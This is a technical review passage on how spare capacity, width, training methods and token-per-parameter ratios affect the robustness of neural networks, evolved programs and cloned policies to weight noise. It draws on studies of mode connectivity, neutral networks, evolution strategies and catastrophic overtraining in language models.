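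Several papers on width and "perturbation stability" are about changes to inputs, and their results don't carry over to changes in weights. If a policy multiplies an input x by a weight w, an error of δ in the input changes the output by wδ, while the same error in the weight changes it by xδ. Width can affect these two changes differently. If w is split into 100 equal weights that sum to w, an error in their shared input has the same effect as before, but independent noise of a fixed size on each weight has ten times the effect.

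### Averaging two wide networks

Another way to study the loss around a trained network is to move its weights toward those of a second network. If the loss stays low all the way along the straight line between them, the two are linearly mode connected. The usual measure is the loss barrier,

B = max over λ of { L(λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θₐ) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)] }

where λ runs from 0 to 1. It measures how far the loss of the blended network rises above a blend of the two original losses.

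Researchers had generally thought that two independently trained networks need matching first. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 5 in one network may do the job of neuron 80 in the other, and averaging their weights without reordering them should ruin both. Ito and colleagues averaged image classifiers without any reordering and found that accuracy at the midpoint improved steadily with width. For their widest networks, the midpoint was nearly as accurate as the originals:

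| Network | Images | Width, compared with standard | Accuracy lost at the midpoint | Accuracy lost with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 16 times | 0.5 points | none |
| Fully connected | Clothing | 16 times | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11 | Ten kinds of objects | 16 times | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20 | Ten kinds of objects | 32 times | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

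The figures are averages over three pairs of networks, and some vary a lot between pairs. The loss recovered less easily than the accuracy, because the averaged network's outputs were too weak and its probabilities too even. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the output scores by a single number fitted on 20% of the test images. On the remaining 80%, the barriers for the widest networks were between 0.013 and 0.087.

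The explanation is that the networks used little of the added width. In the widest networks, most neurons in the second hidden layer received almost no input, and the neurons that were active in one network were mostly inactive in the other. The weight matrices had low rank relative to their width, so they responded to only a few independent patterns of activity. Each network's weights therefore responded little to the other's signals, and the averaged network ran the two side by side at reduced strength.

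The low barriers depended on strong weight decay as well as width. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. When Ito and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and the two networks' signals interfered with each other. Training seems to leave much of the extra width unused under strong weight decay and to use more of it under weak decay. So a large change to the weights can do more harm in one network than in another with the same number of weights, depending on the weight decay used in training.

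Averaging two networks can change their behavior even when the barrier between them is low. The averaged network acts like an ensemble, combining the output scores of both originals. Where the originals would choose different answers, it has to disagree with at least one of them, even if its accuracy matches theirs. Similarly, if one cloned policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average of their steering angles may point straight at it.

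### Wide regions beyond a threshold

*Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) uses statistical physics to calculate when wide regions of good solutions first appear as the number of weights grows in a simplified network, where every learned weight is either +1 or −1. As in Raman and O'Leary's experiment, a student network learns to match a fixed teacher, here by reproducing its labels for random examples. The student receives each example as N random features and learns one weight for each feature. Raising N while keeping the teacher and the number of examples fixed adds spare capacity without changing the task.

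Solutions that fit every example first appear when the number of weights, N, reaches the interpolation threshold. At first they are isolated or lie in small clusters, and practical algorithms can't find them. Wide regions, in which many nearby settings of the weights also fit every example, appear suddenly at a higher value of N. None of the four algorithms that Baldassi and colleagues tested found a perfect fit before that point. Adding more weights can enlarge the wide regions, but isolated solutions remain exponentially more numerous than those in wide regions at every size.

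So spare capacity makes robust solutions possible but not typical. Whether a trained network benefits depends on where training ends, and efficient algorithms tend to reach the wide regions. Baldassi and colleagues also tested more realistic networks numerically and found results consistent with this account.

*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) describes how the wide regions grow around solutions with a high margin, where even the training example closest to the decision boundary is far from it. This suggests that network size and fit are hard to separate in practice, because the extra weights that create a wide region also allow wider margins.

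Physicists usually measure the width of a region by local entropy, which reflects how many good solutions lie nearby. Local energy, the average loss of all nearby settings, including bad ones, is closer to what random noise tests. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) found that regions of high local entropy also have low local energy.

Requiring a perfect fit may also overstate how many weights a wide region needs. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) studied similar binary networks but allowed some training errors. ("Noisy" refers to these errors, not to noise on the weights.) Dense regions of nearly perfect solutions then persisted up to a higher number of examples per weight, and this limit rose with the share of errors allowed. A policy that copies its expert with a few mistakes might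 therefore sit in a wide region with less spare capacity than a perfect copy would need.

### The neighborhood of a language model

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested much larger networks by adding random noise to the trained weights of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The noise had the same absolute standard deviation, 0.005, at every size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, none of the 500 noisy copies of the smallest model matched or beat the original's score, while 64% of the largest model's copies did. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

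The larger models were more robust to the noise, even though its total length was greater. The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 times as many weights as the smallest model, so its noise vector was eight times as long. If the noise had changed which answers were right without changing the average score, about half the noisy copies would have scored at least as well as the original. For the largest model, then, the noise was roughly harmless on average and perhaps slightly helpful.

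The noise was the same at every model size, but the models differed in more than spare capacity. Larger models solve more of the problems before noise is added, so their right answers may have wider margins. Their weights may also differ in typical size, which would make the same absolute noise larger or smaller relative to the weights.

A larger model's behavior can vary more between noisy copies even when its average score holds steady. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies of each model on seven tasks, including math, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Agreement fell as the models grew, meaning that a copy that ranked high on one task was less likely to rank high on another. Gan and Isola interpret this as a sign that many of the copies near a larger model are specialists.

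The ranking measure is weaker evidence for greater drift than for specialization. Ranks show the order of the copies but not how far apart their scores are. If noise damages a small model's general ability, the worst-damaged copies will do badly on every task, so the rankings will agree across tasks. If noise barely affects a large model, small differences and chance will decide the order, and the rankings will disagree even though little has changed. Comparing each copy's answers with the original's would distinguish these cases.

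The loss can stay flat despite this kind of variation because pretraining averages it over many kinds of text, so an improvement on one task can cancel a decline on another. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola varied the training data instead of the size of the network. They trained a network to continue simple curves and then added noise to its weights. When the network had been trained on several types of curve, its noisy copies continued a straight line in many different ways, but when it had been trained only on straight lines, the copies differed very little. This suggests that a policy cloned from demonstrations of one narrow task might have less varied neighbors than a language model, whatever the policy's size.

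Gan and Isola also used the noisy copies to improve performance. Their method, RandOpt, tests thousands of copies on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50 and lets them vote on each new answer. Some of the improvement was only in formatting. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, votes that put a correct answer into the required format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy, and votes that corrected a wrong answer accounted for 12.3.

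Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar improvements without changing any weights. They added a random number to the model's score for each possible token and reused the same numbers at every step and for every question. Selection and voting were unchanged. On a set of competition math problems, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model rose from 63.3% to 74.7% with noise on its weights, and to 81.3% with noise on its output scores. In a larger comparison using Gan and Isola's code, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output noise was better in three and worse in three.

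The improvements therefore don't require a neighborhood of specialists. Further tests supported this conclusion. On the Countdown puzzle, the best single copy gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones. On 200 other problems, the selected copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for random copies and 67.7% for the original model.

Dufour and colleagues measured how well a simple approximation predicts the effect of weight noise, but they did not test whether larger models tolerate the noise better, and their language experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters. The approximation treats the change in each output score as proportional to the change in the weights. It correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's first-choice token with noise of 0.001, 47.2% with 0.004, and 25.3% with 0.006. Gan and Isola's comparison across model sizes used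 noise of 0.005. The Hessian formula also assumes small changes, so curvature measured at the trained weights may be a poor guide to the effect of noise that large.

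## Neutral networks in evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation improves programs and neural networks by changing them at random and keeping the versions that work best. Curvature describes the effect of small weight changes, but many of these random changes are too large for it to describe. Researchers in the field often instead use a measure from biology, the share of random changes that leave behavior unchanged. Spare capacity can raise that share. It can also let a program change greatly inside while still passing every test, which makes its behavior outside the tests less certain.

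### Neutral mutations

A genotype is the stored description of an organism or program, and a phenotype is what that description produces. For a cloned policy, the genotype is the list of weights and the phenotype is the behavior. Fitness is the score that determines which genotypes survive. A mutation is neutral if it changes the genotype but not the fitness. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with equal fitness, connected by single mutations. Despite the similar name, it is not a neural network.

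The standard example of a neutral network comes from RNA, a chain of four chemical letters (A, C, G and U) that folds as some of its letters pair up. The sequence is the genotype and the pattern of pairs is the phenotype. G can pair with either C or U, so changing a C to a U may leave the fold unchanged. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) maps a neutral network of 51,028 sequences, each 18 letters long, that all fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 possible single-letter mutations. On average, 12.0 of these keep the sequence on the network, but the number ranges from 1 to 24, so sequences with the same fold differ greatly in how well they withstand mutation.

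Systems with continuous parameters can have large neutral sets too. In *The role of computation in complex regulatory networks*, Fernández and Solé describe a simulation of the genes that mark out a fruit fly's body segments. The simulation has 48 unknown parameters, and many different combinations of values produce the correct pattern of gene activity.

### Where a population settles

Van Nimwegen and colleagues proved that a large population does not spread evenly over a neutral network. In their model, individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness, and each child receives one random mutation with probability μ. Children whose mutations take them off the network have much lower fitness and leave few descendants. An individual with many neutral neighbors has fewer such children, so its lineage grows, even though robustness does not raise its own fitness.

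Let P_s be the share of the population at genotype s, and let ⟨d⟩ be the population's average number of neutral neighbors. Once the shares stop changing,

⟨d⟩ · P_s = sum of P_t over all neutral neighbors t of s

The adjacency matrix of the network has a 1 wherever two of its genotypes are one mutation apart and a 0 everywhere else. The equation means that multiplying this matrix by the list of shares gives the same list multiplied by ⟨d⟩, so ⟨d⟩ is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Shares cannot be negative, and in a connected network only the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector with no negative entries. In a large enough population, the average number of neutral neighbors therefore equals the largest eigenvalue, whatever the mutation rate or the network's fitness advantage.

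Suppose a genotype is two binary digits, and 00, 01 and 11 work but 10 doesn't. The working genotypes form a line, with 01 in the middle.

| Genotype | Neutral neighbors | Share if spread evenly | Share after evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| 01 | 2 | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| 11 | 1 | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Average neighbors | | 1.33 | 1.41 |

The rows of the adjacency matrix are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Its largest eigenvalue is √2 (about 1.41), and the evolved shares are in the ratio 1 to √2 to 1.

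The largest eigenvalue of the RNA network is 15.7. Van Nimwegen and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences, starting from genotypes with either 5 or 24 neutral neighbors, and the average number of neutral neighbors converged to 15.7 each time. That is 31% above the average of 12.0 for sequences spread evenly across the network, and it raises the chance that a random mutation is harmless from about 22% to 29%.

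The gain requires a large population that mutates often. If the population size times the mutation rate is well below 1, nearly every individual has the same genotype. Occasionally a neutral mutant takes over, so the population drifts across the network and spends equal time at every genotype. In the RNA simulations, the average stayed near 12.0 when the product was below 1 and reached 15.7 only when the product was about 500. Behavior cloning usually trains a single network by gradient descent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect cloned policies to become more robust in this way.

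Szöllősi and Derényi (2008), in *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness*, calculated this effect for two kinds of random neutral network, using 100,000 networks of each kind and 200 genotypes per network. With mutation alone, populations had about 1.7 times as many neutral neighbors as they would have if spread evenly across the network. Recombination, which combines parts of two parents, raised this to 2.0–2.2 times when it was as frequent as mutation. It produces genotypes that lie between existing ones, which pulls the population toward the well-connected middle of the network.

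A robust genotype can even beat a fitter one. If q is the share of mutations that are neutral, the balance between selection and mutation gives a population an average fitness of

f · [1 − μ(1 − q)]

where f is the fitness of its genotype before mutation. Suppose a fragile genotype has a fitness of 1.2 but only 20% of its mutations are neutral, while a robust one has a fitness of 1.0 and 90% neutral mutations. At a mutation rate of 0.1, the fragile population averages 1.10 and the robust one 0.99. At a rate of 0.5, the averages are 0.72 and 0.95, so the robust population wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

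### Adding letters that do nothing

To add spare capacity to the two-digit example, suppose every genotype gains m extra digits that never affect the phenotype. Each genotype then has 2 + m possible mutations, and the largest eigenvalue rises from √2 to √2 + m, so the average number of harmful mutations stays at 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

| Extra digits | Chance that one random mutation is harmless | Expected harmful mutations if each digit has a 1% chance of changing |
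|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0.006 |
| 8 | 94% | 0.006 |
| 98 | 99.4% | 0.006 |

The extra digits absorb most of the damage if every genotype receives exactly one mutation, but they make no difference if each digit has its own chance of mutating. Flat directions in the loss likewise diluted noise of a fixed total length but not absolute noise. Van Nimwegen and colleagues used at most one mutation per child, and several well-known experiments on redundancy also apply one mutation to each system, whatever its size.

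In *The Role of Redundancy in the Robustness of Random Boolean Networks* (2005), Gershenson, Kauffman and Shmulevich studied networks whose nodes are either 0 or 1. A lookup table sets each node's next value from the current values of several others. The researchers started with seven nodes and added duplicates of randomly chosen ones. They then flipped one random entry in one table and measured how much the network's next state changed, averaged over all possible starting states. The effect of the flip shrank exponentially as they added duplicates.

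A single mutation affects a smaller share of a larger network, whether or not the extra nodes are duplicates, so Gershenson and colleagues also compared networks of equal size. Networks with seven ordinary nodes and three duplicates changed less than networks with ten ordinary nodes, especially when each node took input from many others. Redundant links, which are inputs that never affect a node's output, gave no protection. A mutation can turn an unused input into a used one about as easily as the reverse.

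Gershenson and colleagues attribute the benefit of duplicates to one copy keeping the old function when the other mutates. But their test ran for only one step, in which a flipped table entry can change only the node whose table contains it. If that node has k inputs, the change appears in one of every 2ᵏ states. Duplicating a node adds an input to every node that reads it, which doubles the size of their tables and halves the share of states that a flip in them affects. Larger tables are therefore enough to explain the advantage at equal size. Showing that one copy can stand in for the other would require a test with more steps.

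### Redundancy and growth in software

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) found that many random changes to ordinary programs are harmless, although programmers generally regard software as brittle. They copied, deleted or swapped single statements or machine instructions in 22 programs, including four sorting routines and 14 production projects. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%. They mutated only code that the tests ran, to avoid counting changes to unused code.

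The averages were 26.7% for the small sorting programs and 43.7% for the much larger production systems. Size may contribute to that difference, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The tests ran all the code in the sorting programs but only about 38% of it in the production systems, and weaker tests miss more damage.

Genetic programming breeds programs by crossover, which replaces part of one program with part of another. The offspring tend to accumulate useless code, called bloat, and a long-standing explanation is that bloat shields the working code from crossover. Suppose a program has 50 instructions, all of them working, and crossover replaces one at random. It always hits working code, but adding 50 idle instructions halves that chance. If crossover instead replaced each instruction with a fixed probability, the idle instructions would not protect the working ones.

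Schulte and colleagues tested program growth using mutation instead of crossover. They made 100 neutral variants of an insertion-sort program with 175 assembly instructions, then repeatedly mutated them and kept only the neutral results. After 250 rounds, the programs were both longer and more robust. In a second run, they rejected any variant longer than the original, and robustness rose only slightly. Most of the gain in the first run therefore probably came from added code, and a smaller part from rearranging existing code. They tested only one small program this way.

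### What the tests leave out

Whether a mutation counts as neutral depends on the tests. When Schulte and colleagues checked only whether mutants of a bubble-sort program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% passed. About 26% passed a full test of the sorted output.

They also examined 35 neutral variants of the bubble-sort program by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly, but at least 29 behaved differently from the original in ways the specification allowed. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables with no effect on the result, and six did redundant work.

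Some neutral variants differed in more important ways, such as fixing a bug. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and set aside the tests for those bugs. They generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix a planted bug. Only about 3% of the fixes changed the line that contained the bug. Most worked around it by changing another part of the program.

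Here neutral drift was useful because it produced new behavior without losing any that the tests covered. Biologists similarly argue that a population can move across a neutral network without losing its current function, and that different parts of the network border on different new phenotypes. Neutrality can therefore protect an old function and make new ones easier to find. But the hidden tests checked only for repairs, so they could not show how many variants had damaged untested behavior.

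### Free directions in a cloned policy

For a cloned policy, the demonstrations serve as the tests. Suppose a policy steers by multiplying each of three sensor readings by its own weight and adding the results. The third sensor measures headlight glare, and it read zero in every demonstration because they all took place in daylight. Changing the third weight from 0 to 5 therefore doesn't change the policy's steering output in any demonstration. At night, when the glare sensor reads 0.2, the same change moves the output by 1.

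Suppose a linear policy has d weights and the demonstrations contain n independent states. Matching the expert exactly in those states imposes n constraints, so the weights can still move in d − n independent directions, which span the null space, without changing any demonstrated action.

How much a new action can drift also depends on how far the weights move. The table gives the typical change in the action for a state unlike the demonstrations, assuming 100 constraints, sensor readings of about 1 and weights of about 1/√d. Noise moves the weights only in the free directions, so the demonstrated actions don't change.

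| Weights | Free directions | Absolute noise of 0.01 | Relative noise of 1% | Fixed total length of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Only under absolute noise does the drift keep growing, and with 10,000 weights it is as large as a typical action.

Ordinary noise moves the weights in constrained directions as well as free ones, so it also disturbs demonstrated actions. Selection can leave only the free movement by discarding every change that alters a demonstrated action. Continued training on the old demonstrations can do the same while noise disturbs the weights. For a linear policy, each training step is a weighted sum of the demonstrated states, so it can correct errors on those states but never reverses movement along a free direction. Noise therefore builds up in the free directions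 in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, though weight decay would limit this drift.

The same geometry can make large models look safer to modify than they are. In a policy with 10,000 weights and 100 constraints, a random move has on average only 1% of its squared length in the constrained directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves more generally that an unrelated random update to a large network will almost certainly miss a small set of sensitive directions. But it reports that real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction, because new training data do not push the weights in random directions.

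### Training on mutated copies

Some training methods mutate the weights as they search, which gives them a reason to find robust policies. Evolution strategies (ES) keep one network with weights θ. In each round they make many copies with random noise added, run each copy in the environment, and move θ toward the copies that scored best. Over many copies, this raises the average score

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε)

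where R is the return (the total reward from a rollout), ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every weight, and σ sets its size. Like training with injected noise, this favors wide peaks over narrow ones.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) argued that evolution strategies (ES) differ from methods that use tiny changes to estimate the slope of the return at the parameters θ, because ES optimizes the average return over many perturbed copies of θ. In its experiments, policies trained with ES withstood weight noise better than policies from gradient-based training.

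*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) replies that the distinction fades in large networks. With many weights, every noise vector has nearly the same length, about σ times the square root of the number of weights. The ES update then becomes almost proportional to a finite-difference estimate, which divides each change in return by the length of the step that caused it. But those steps are as long as the ES noise vectors, about 20 for a million weights and σ = 0.02. The proof therefore doesn't show that ES behaves like a method using tiny steps, or that its preference for wide peaks disappears as networks grow.

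*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with two other ways of training policies. A genetic algorithm (GA) keeps an archive of networks, adds noise to some of them, and retains the highest-scoring parents and offspring. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, follows an estimated gradient of the reward. The comparison concerns how training shapes the region around a policy, and it applies only indirectly to cloning because all three methods learn from reward rather than demonstrations.

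For the smaller policies, they measured this region, or neighborhood, in four steps:

1. Take the policy at the end of training on a task. For ES and the GA, use the average weights of the population.
2. Add random noise to each group of weights, with a length equal to a fraction r of the group's own length.
3. Do this 64 times and count how many copies still solve the task, meaning that they reach at least half of a reference return on a scale where an untrained network scores zero.
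4. Repeat with different values of r. The neighborhood width is the value at which half the copies fail.

They measured only policies that had solved their task, because a failed policy would keep failing under noise and could look very stable. The next table gives the widths as multiples of PPO's.

| Environment | Policy weights | ES | GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 386 | 34 | 15 |
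| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 435 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | 371 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| MiniGrid (find a goal in a room) | 7,758 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

ES had wider neighborhoods than PPO in all four environments. Across 13 versions of these tasks, they were a median of 3.9 times as wide, and this median ranged from 2.2 to 5.7 under other definitions of width. PPO's policies were no more stable along the path that its own training later took, which was tested because PPO changes its weights along a gradient and random noise might be an unfair test of it.

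The GA's result on MountainCar suggests that exposure to noise during training widens the neighborhood. Nisioti and colleagues used a GA there that could reduce its own mutation size, which fell to its minimum of 0.00001 for the second half of training. Selection no longer tested policies against meaningful noise, and the final neighborhood was only a third as wide as PPO's.

ES had a much smaller advantage on larger policies. Nisioti and colleagues added absolute noise to policies for a running robot (19,590 weights) and for physics puzzles (1,128,256 weights), and measured how often it changed the policies' actions. PPO's actions changed 1.05 to 1.78 times as often as those of ES. On the puzzles they also measured the return, which was about equal for ES and PPO. Noise of 0.02 made 6% of ES copies, 7% of PPO copies and 28% of GA copies lose a level they had solved.

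Those nearly equal figures depend on using absolute noise. On the puzzles, the typical weight was 3.1 for ES and 0.12 for PPO, so the same noise was about 0.6% of an ES weight and 17% of a PPO weight. Relative noise would probably have favored PPO by a wide margin.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, expected policies from evolutionary methods to be more robust. They tested policies for 13 Atari games, using three training runs of each method, by adding noise only to the weights of the image-processing layers, which had the same design in every policy. They found no clear trend across all the methods, but two gradient-based methods, A2C and IMPALA, held up better than two evolutionary ones, ES and a GA. If the noise was the same size for every policy, it may have been larger relative to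 the ES weights, because ES training included weight decay.

### Extra parameters and extra curved directions

None of these comparisons varied policy size on a fixed task. Nisioti and colleagues tested the larger policies on harder tasks, with a different kind of neuron and a different measure of width, so the shrinking advantage of ES is weak evidence about spare capacity.

The experimenters tested the question more directly on an artificial landscape, a formula that assigns a score to every setting of 128 parameters. The search had to find a peak that scored well on two alternating tasks, and the experimenters varied how many parameters affected the score. When only 2 did, both ES and the GA found the peak and stayed there in all 24 runs, as they did in a landscape with just two parameters. When 32 or more did, the GA always failed. When all 128 did, ES succeeded in every run if the valleys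 between peaks were shallow and in none if they were deep.

In that landscape, parameters that affected the score made the search harder, while the others did no harm. The test measured whether a method could find a good solution, not whether the solution would survive later damage. Large language models may have relatively few directions in weight space that matter for a given task. As evidence, Gan and Isola cite a model that learned math reasoning through updates to only 13 parameters.

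### Neutral drift and forgetting

A wide neighborhood can help a policy learn a new task without losing an old one. Nisioti and colleagues trained policies on sequences of 20 tasks that differed in their sensor offsets, their physics or the order of the actions. Some sequences alternated between two tasks. To test whether consecutive tasks shared solutions, they added noise equal to 10% of the weights' length to copies of a policy and counted the copies that solved both tasks. Methods with larger shared neighborhoods were better at learning new tasks while remembering old ones, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The relationship also held among methods within each task setting, so differences in task difficulty don't fully explain it.

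ES forgot less than the GA in every setting, while the GA was often better at learning the new task. Neutral drift may explain part of the difference. In a second artificial landscape, the solutions to two tasks overlapped on a plateau where every point scored equally well on both. ES stayed on the plateau. The GA also found it, but selection did not favor any point on it over another, so the GA's archive drifted toward the edge. When the task switched, selection pulled the archive toward solutions that worked only for the current task. The GA ended on the plateau in only 1 of 24 runs, but stayed there in 21 when mutations were much smaller.

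The real policies drifted too. On the small control tasks, the GA's weights grew by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. Scaling up a layer in these networks does not change which action scores highest, so selection did not limit the growth. The growth didn't prevent the GA from learning new tasks.

Members of a drifting population can solve a task in different ways, and a policy with their average weights may not solve it. On an unchanging MountainCar task, the best member of a standard GA reached the goal, but in half the runs the policy with the average weights never did. Nisioti and colleagues think this happened because many policies had the same score and the archive spread out among them.

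How well a method retains an old task depends on both the width of its neighborhood and how far it moves when it learns the next task. On MiniGrid, 94% of ES copies and 70% of GA copies solved both tasks with 10% noise. When the noise instead matched the distance each method moved during the next task, the figures were 76% and 27%. Small steps alone did not fully preserve performance, though. When the pole in CartPole changed length, PPO with an eighth of the usual updates kept about two-thirds of the best return on the old task, while ES kept all of it.

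The same stability can prevent learning. When the experimenters reversed the order of the actions in Acrobot and MountainCar, ES learned one order and never the other. All its noisy copies scored about equally badly on the reversed task, so ES had no direction to move in. The GA learned both orders but forgot each one when it learned the other.

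## Sensitivity and the amount of training data per parameter

A network's spare capacity depends on the task as well as the number of weights, so an experimenter can reduce it without changing the network's size by giving the network more to learn. Language models suit this kind of experiment because text is plentiful and some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The usual measure is the token-parameter ratio, D/p, which is the number of training tokens (D) divided by the number of parameters (p).

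*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites a recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Developers often train small models on far more data than this because small models are cheaper to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

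A model trained on many tokens per parameter should have little spare capacity. If a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, the estimate for the GPT family, it has 0.18 bits of storage for each training token at 20 tokens per parameter and only 0.002 at 1,900. With so little storage per token, it can keep only patterns that many passages share, not the text itself. As training packs more patterns into the same weights, each weight affects more of them, so an error in one weight should do more damage.

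### What else changes with longer training

The ratio of training tokens to parameters is an imperfect measure of spare capacity. It doesn't account for how much there is to learn from the tokens, so adding a million pages of nearly identical text would raise it without using up much capacity. Doubling the data and halving the network would also both double the ratio, but they could affect stability differently.

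Longer training changes other things besides spare capacity. The weights may grow or shrink, which alters the harm from noise of a fixed size even if the behavior stays the same. Margins tend to widen as the fit improves, which should make right answers harder to change. Most training programs also lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) toward the end, so early and late checkpoints usually differ in that too. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the fragility of long-trained models to this reduction and argue that a shortage of capacity can't fully explain it.

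### When more pretraining makes a model worse

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. They trained each checkpoint on 180,000 example instructions and responses from the Anthropic-HH dataset, chose the best learning rate for each, and averaged three fine-tuning runs. Before fine-tuning, the model improved with every increase in pretraining, its initial training on general text. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and did about as well as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. It was also up to 3% worse at following instructions.

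Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Beyond some point, more pretraining improves the original model but makes the modified one worse. The effect varied with the new task. When they trained the checkpoints to handle images, the one with the most pretraining did as well as the others on image tests but lost more of its ability on some text tests.

Catastrophic overtraining was not found in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The slack explanation predicts this, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter, a ratio that OLMo-1B passed long before its decline began. But the larger models also differed from OLMo-1B in other ways. OLMo-2-7B, for example, belongs to a later generation.

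The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. For the 30-million-parameter model, the ratio ran from about 130 to 4,300. (These counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers.) They then added random noise ε to the trained weights θ:

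θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Σ holds the variances of the weights' random starting values, so γ sets the noise as a multiple of the typical size of each layer's weights before training. For a given γ, models with the same number of parameters received equally large noise however long they had trained, so within a layer the noise was absolute, not scaled to the trained weights.

At every noise level, the harm grew with the number of training tokens, a pattern that Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. They measured the harm as a rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The pattern must also hold for the loss itself, because longer-trained models start with a lower perplexity, and the same rise in loss adds less to a low perplexity than to a high one.

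The perplexity of the noisy models fell and then rose as training continued. At first, extra training improved the models more than it made them fragile, but later the fragility outweighed the improvement. With larger noise, perplexity began to rise after fewer tokens.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. It resembled a fixed-size change to the weights, because it moved them roughly the same distance regardless of the amount of pretraining. When Springer and colleagues instead chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and task, the damage disappeared on some tasks but remained on others.

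The controlled runs keep the network size, final learning rate and noise size fixed. However, the models trained for longer also fit the data better, and the scale of their weights may have changed.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examines how much small disturbances affect the outcome of later training, and reports that longer pretraining made small vision models more stable but could make the language models BERT and OLMo less so. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares an abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual one in OLMo-1B, and concludes that the damage from overtraining depends partly on how training moves from pretraining to instruction data.

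### Fragility without a shortage of capacity

Springer and colleagues also analyzed a simple network that becomes more sensitive as it learns. It has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and must reproduce a d × d matrix A as the product W₁W₂. The matrix is a sum of d independent patterns, or features, with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Starting from very small weights, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Learning feature n lowers the loss by σₙ².

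Now suppose every weight receives absolute noise with standard deviation γ. Each layer carries the feature at a strength of √σₙ, which multiplies the noise in the other layer. Together, the two layers add 2dγ²σₙ to the expected loss. The net change from learning feature n is therefore

σₙ · (2dγ² − σₙ)

Learning the feature makes the noisy network worse if σₙ is less than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5.

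| Strength of the feature | Change in loss from learning it, without noise | Change in loss from learning it, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

As features get weaker, the benefit of learning them falls with the square of their strength, while the harm from noise falls only linearly. If the weakest features lie below the threshold, further training must eventually do more harm than good.

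Fine-tuning has a similar effect in this network. Features the network never learned stay at zero, but learned ones move from their old strength toward the strength the new task requires. Each learned feature therefore adds roughly the square of the difference between these two strengths to the loss on the old task.

This network always has enough capacity for all d features. It becomes fragile because each feature it learns is one more that the noise can disturb. Progressive sensitivity alone therefore does not show that a network has used up its spare capacity.

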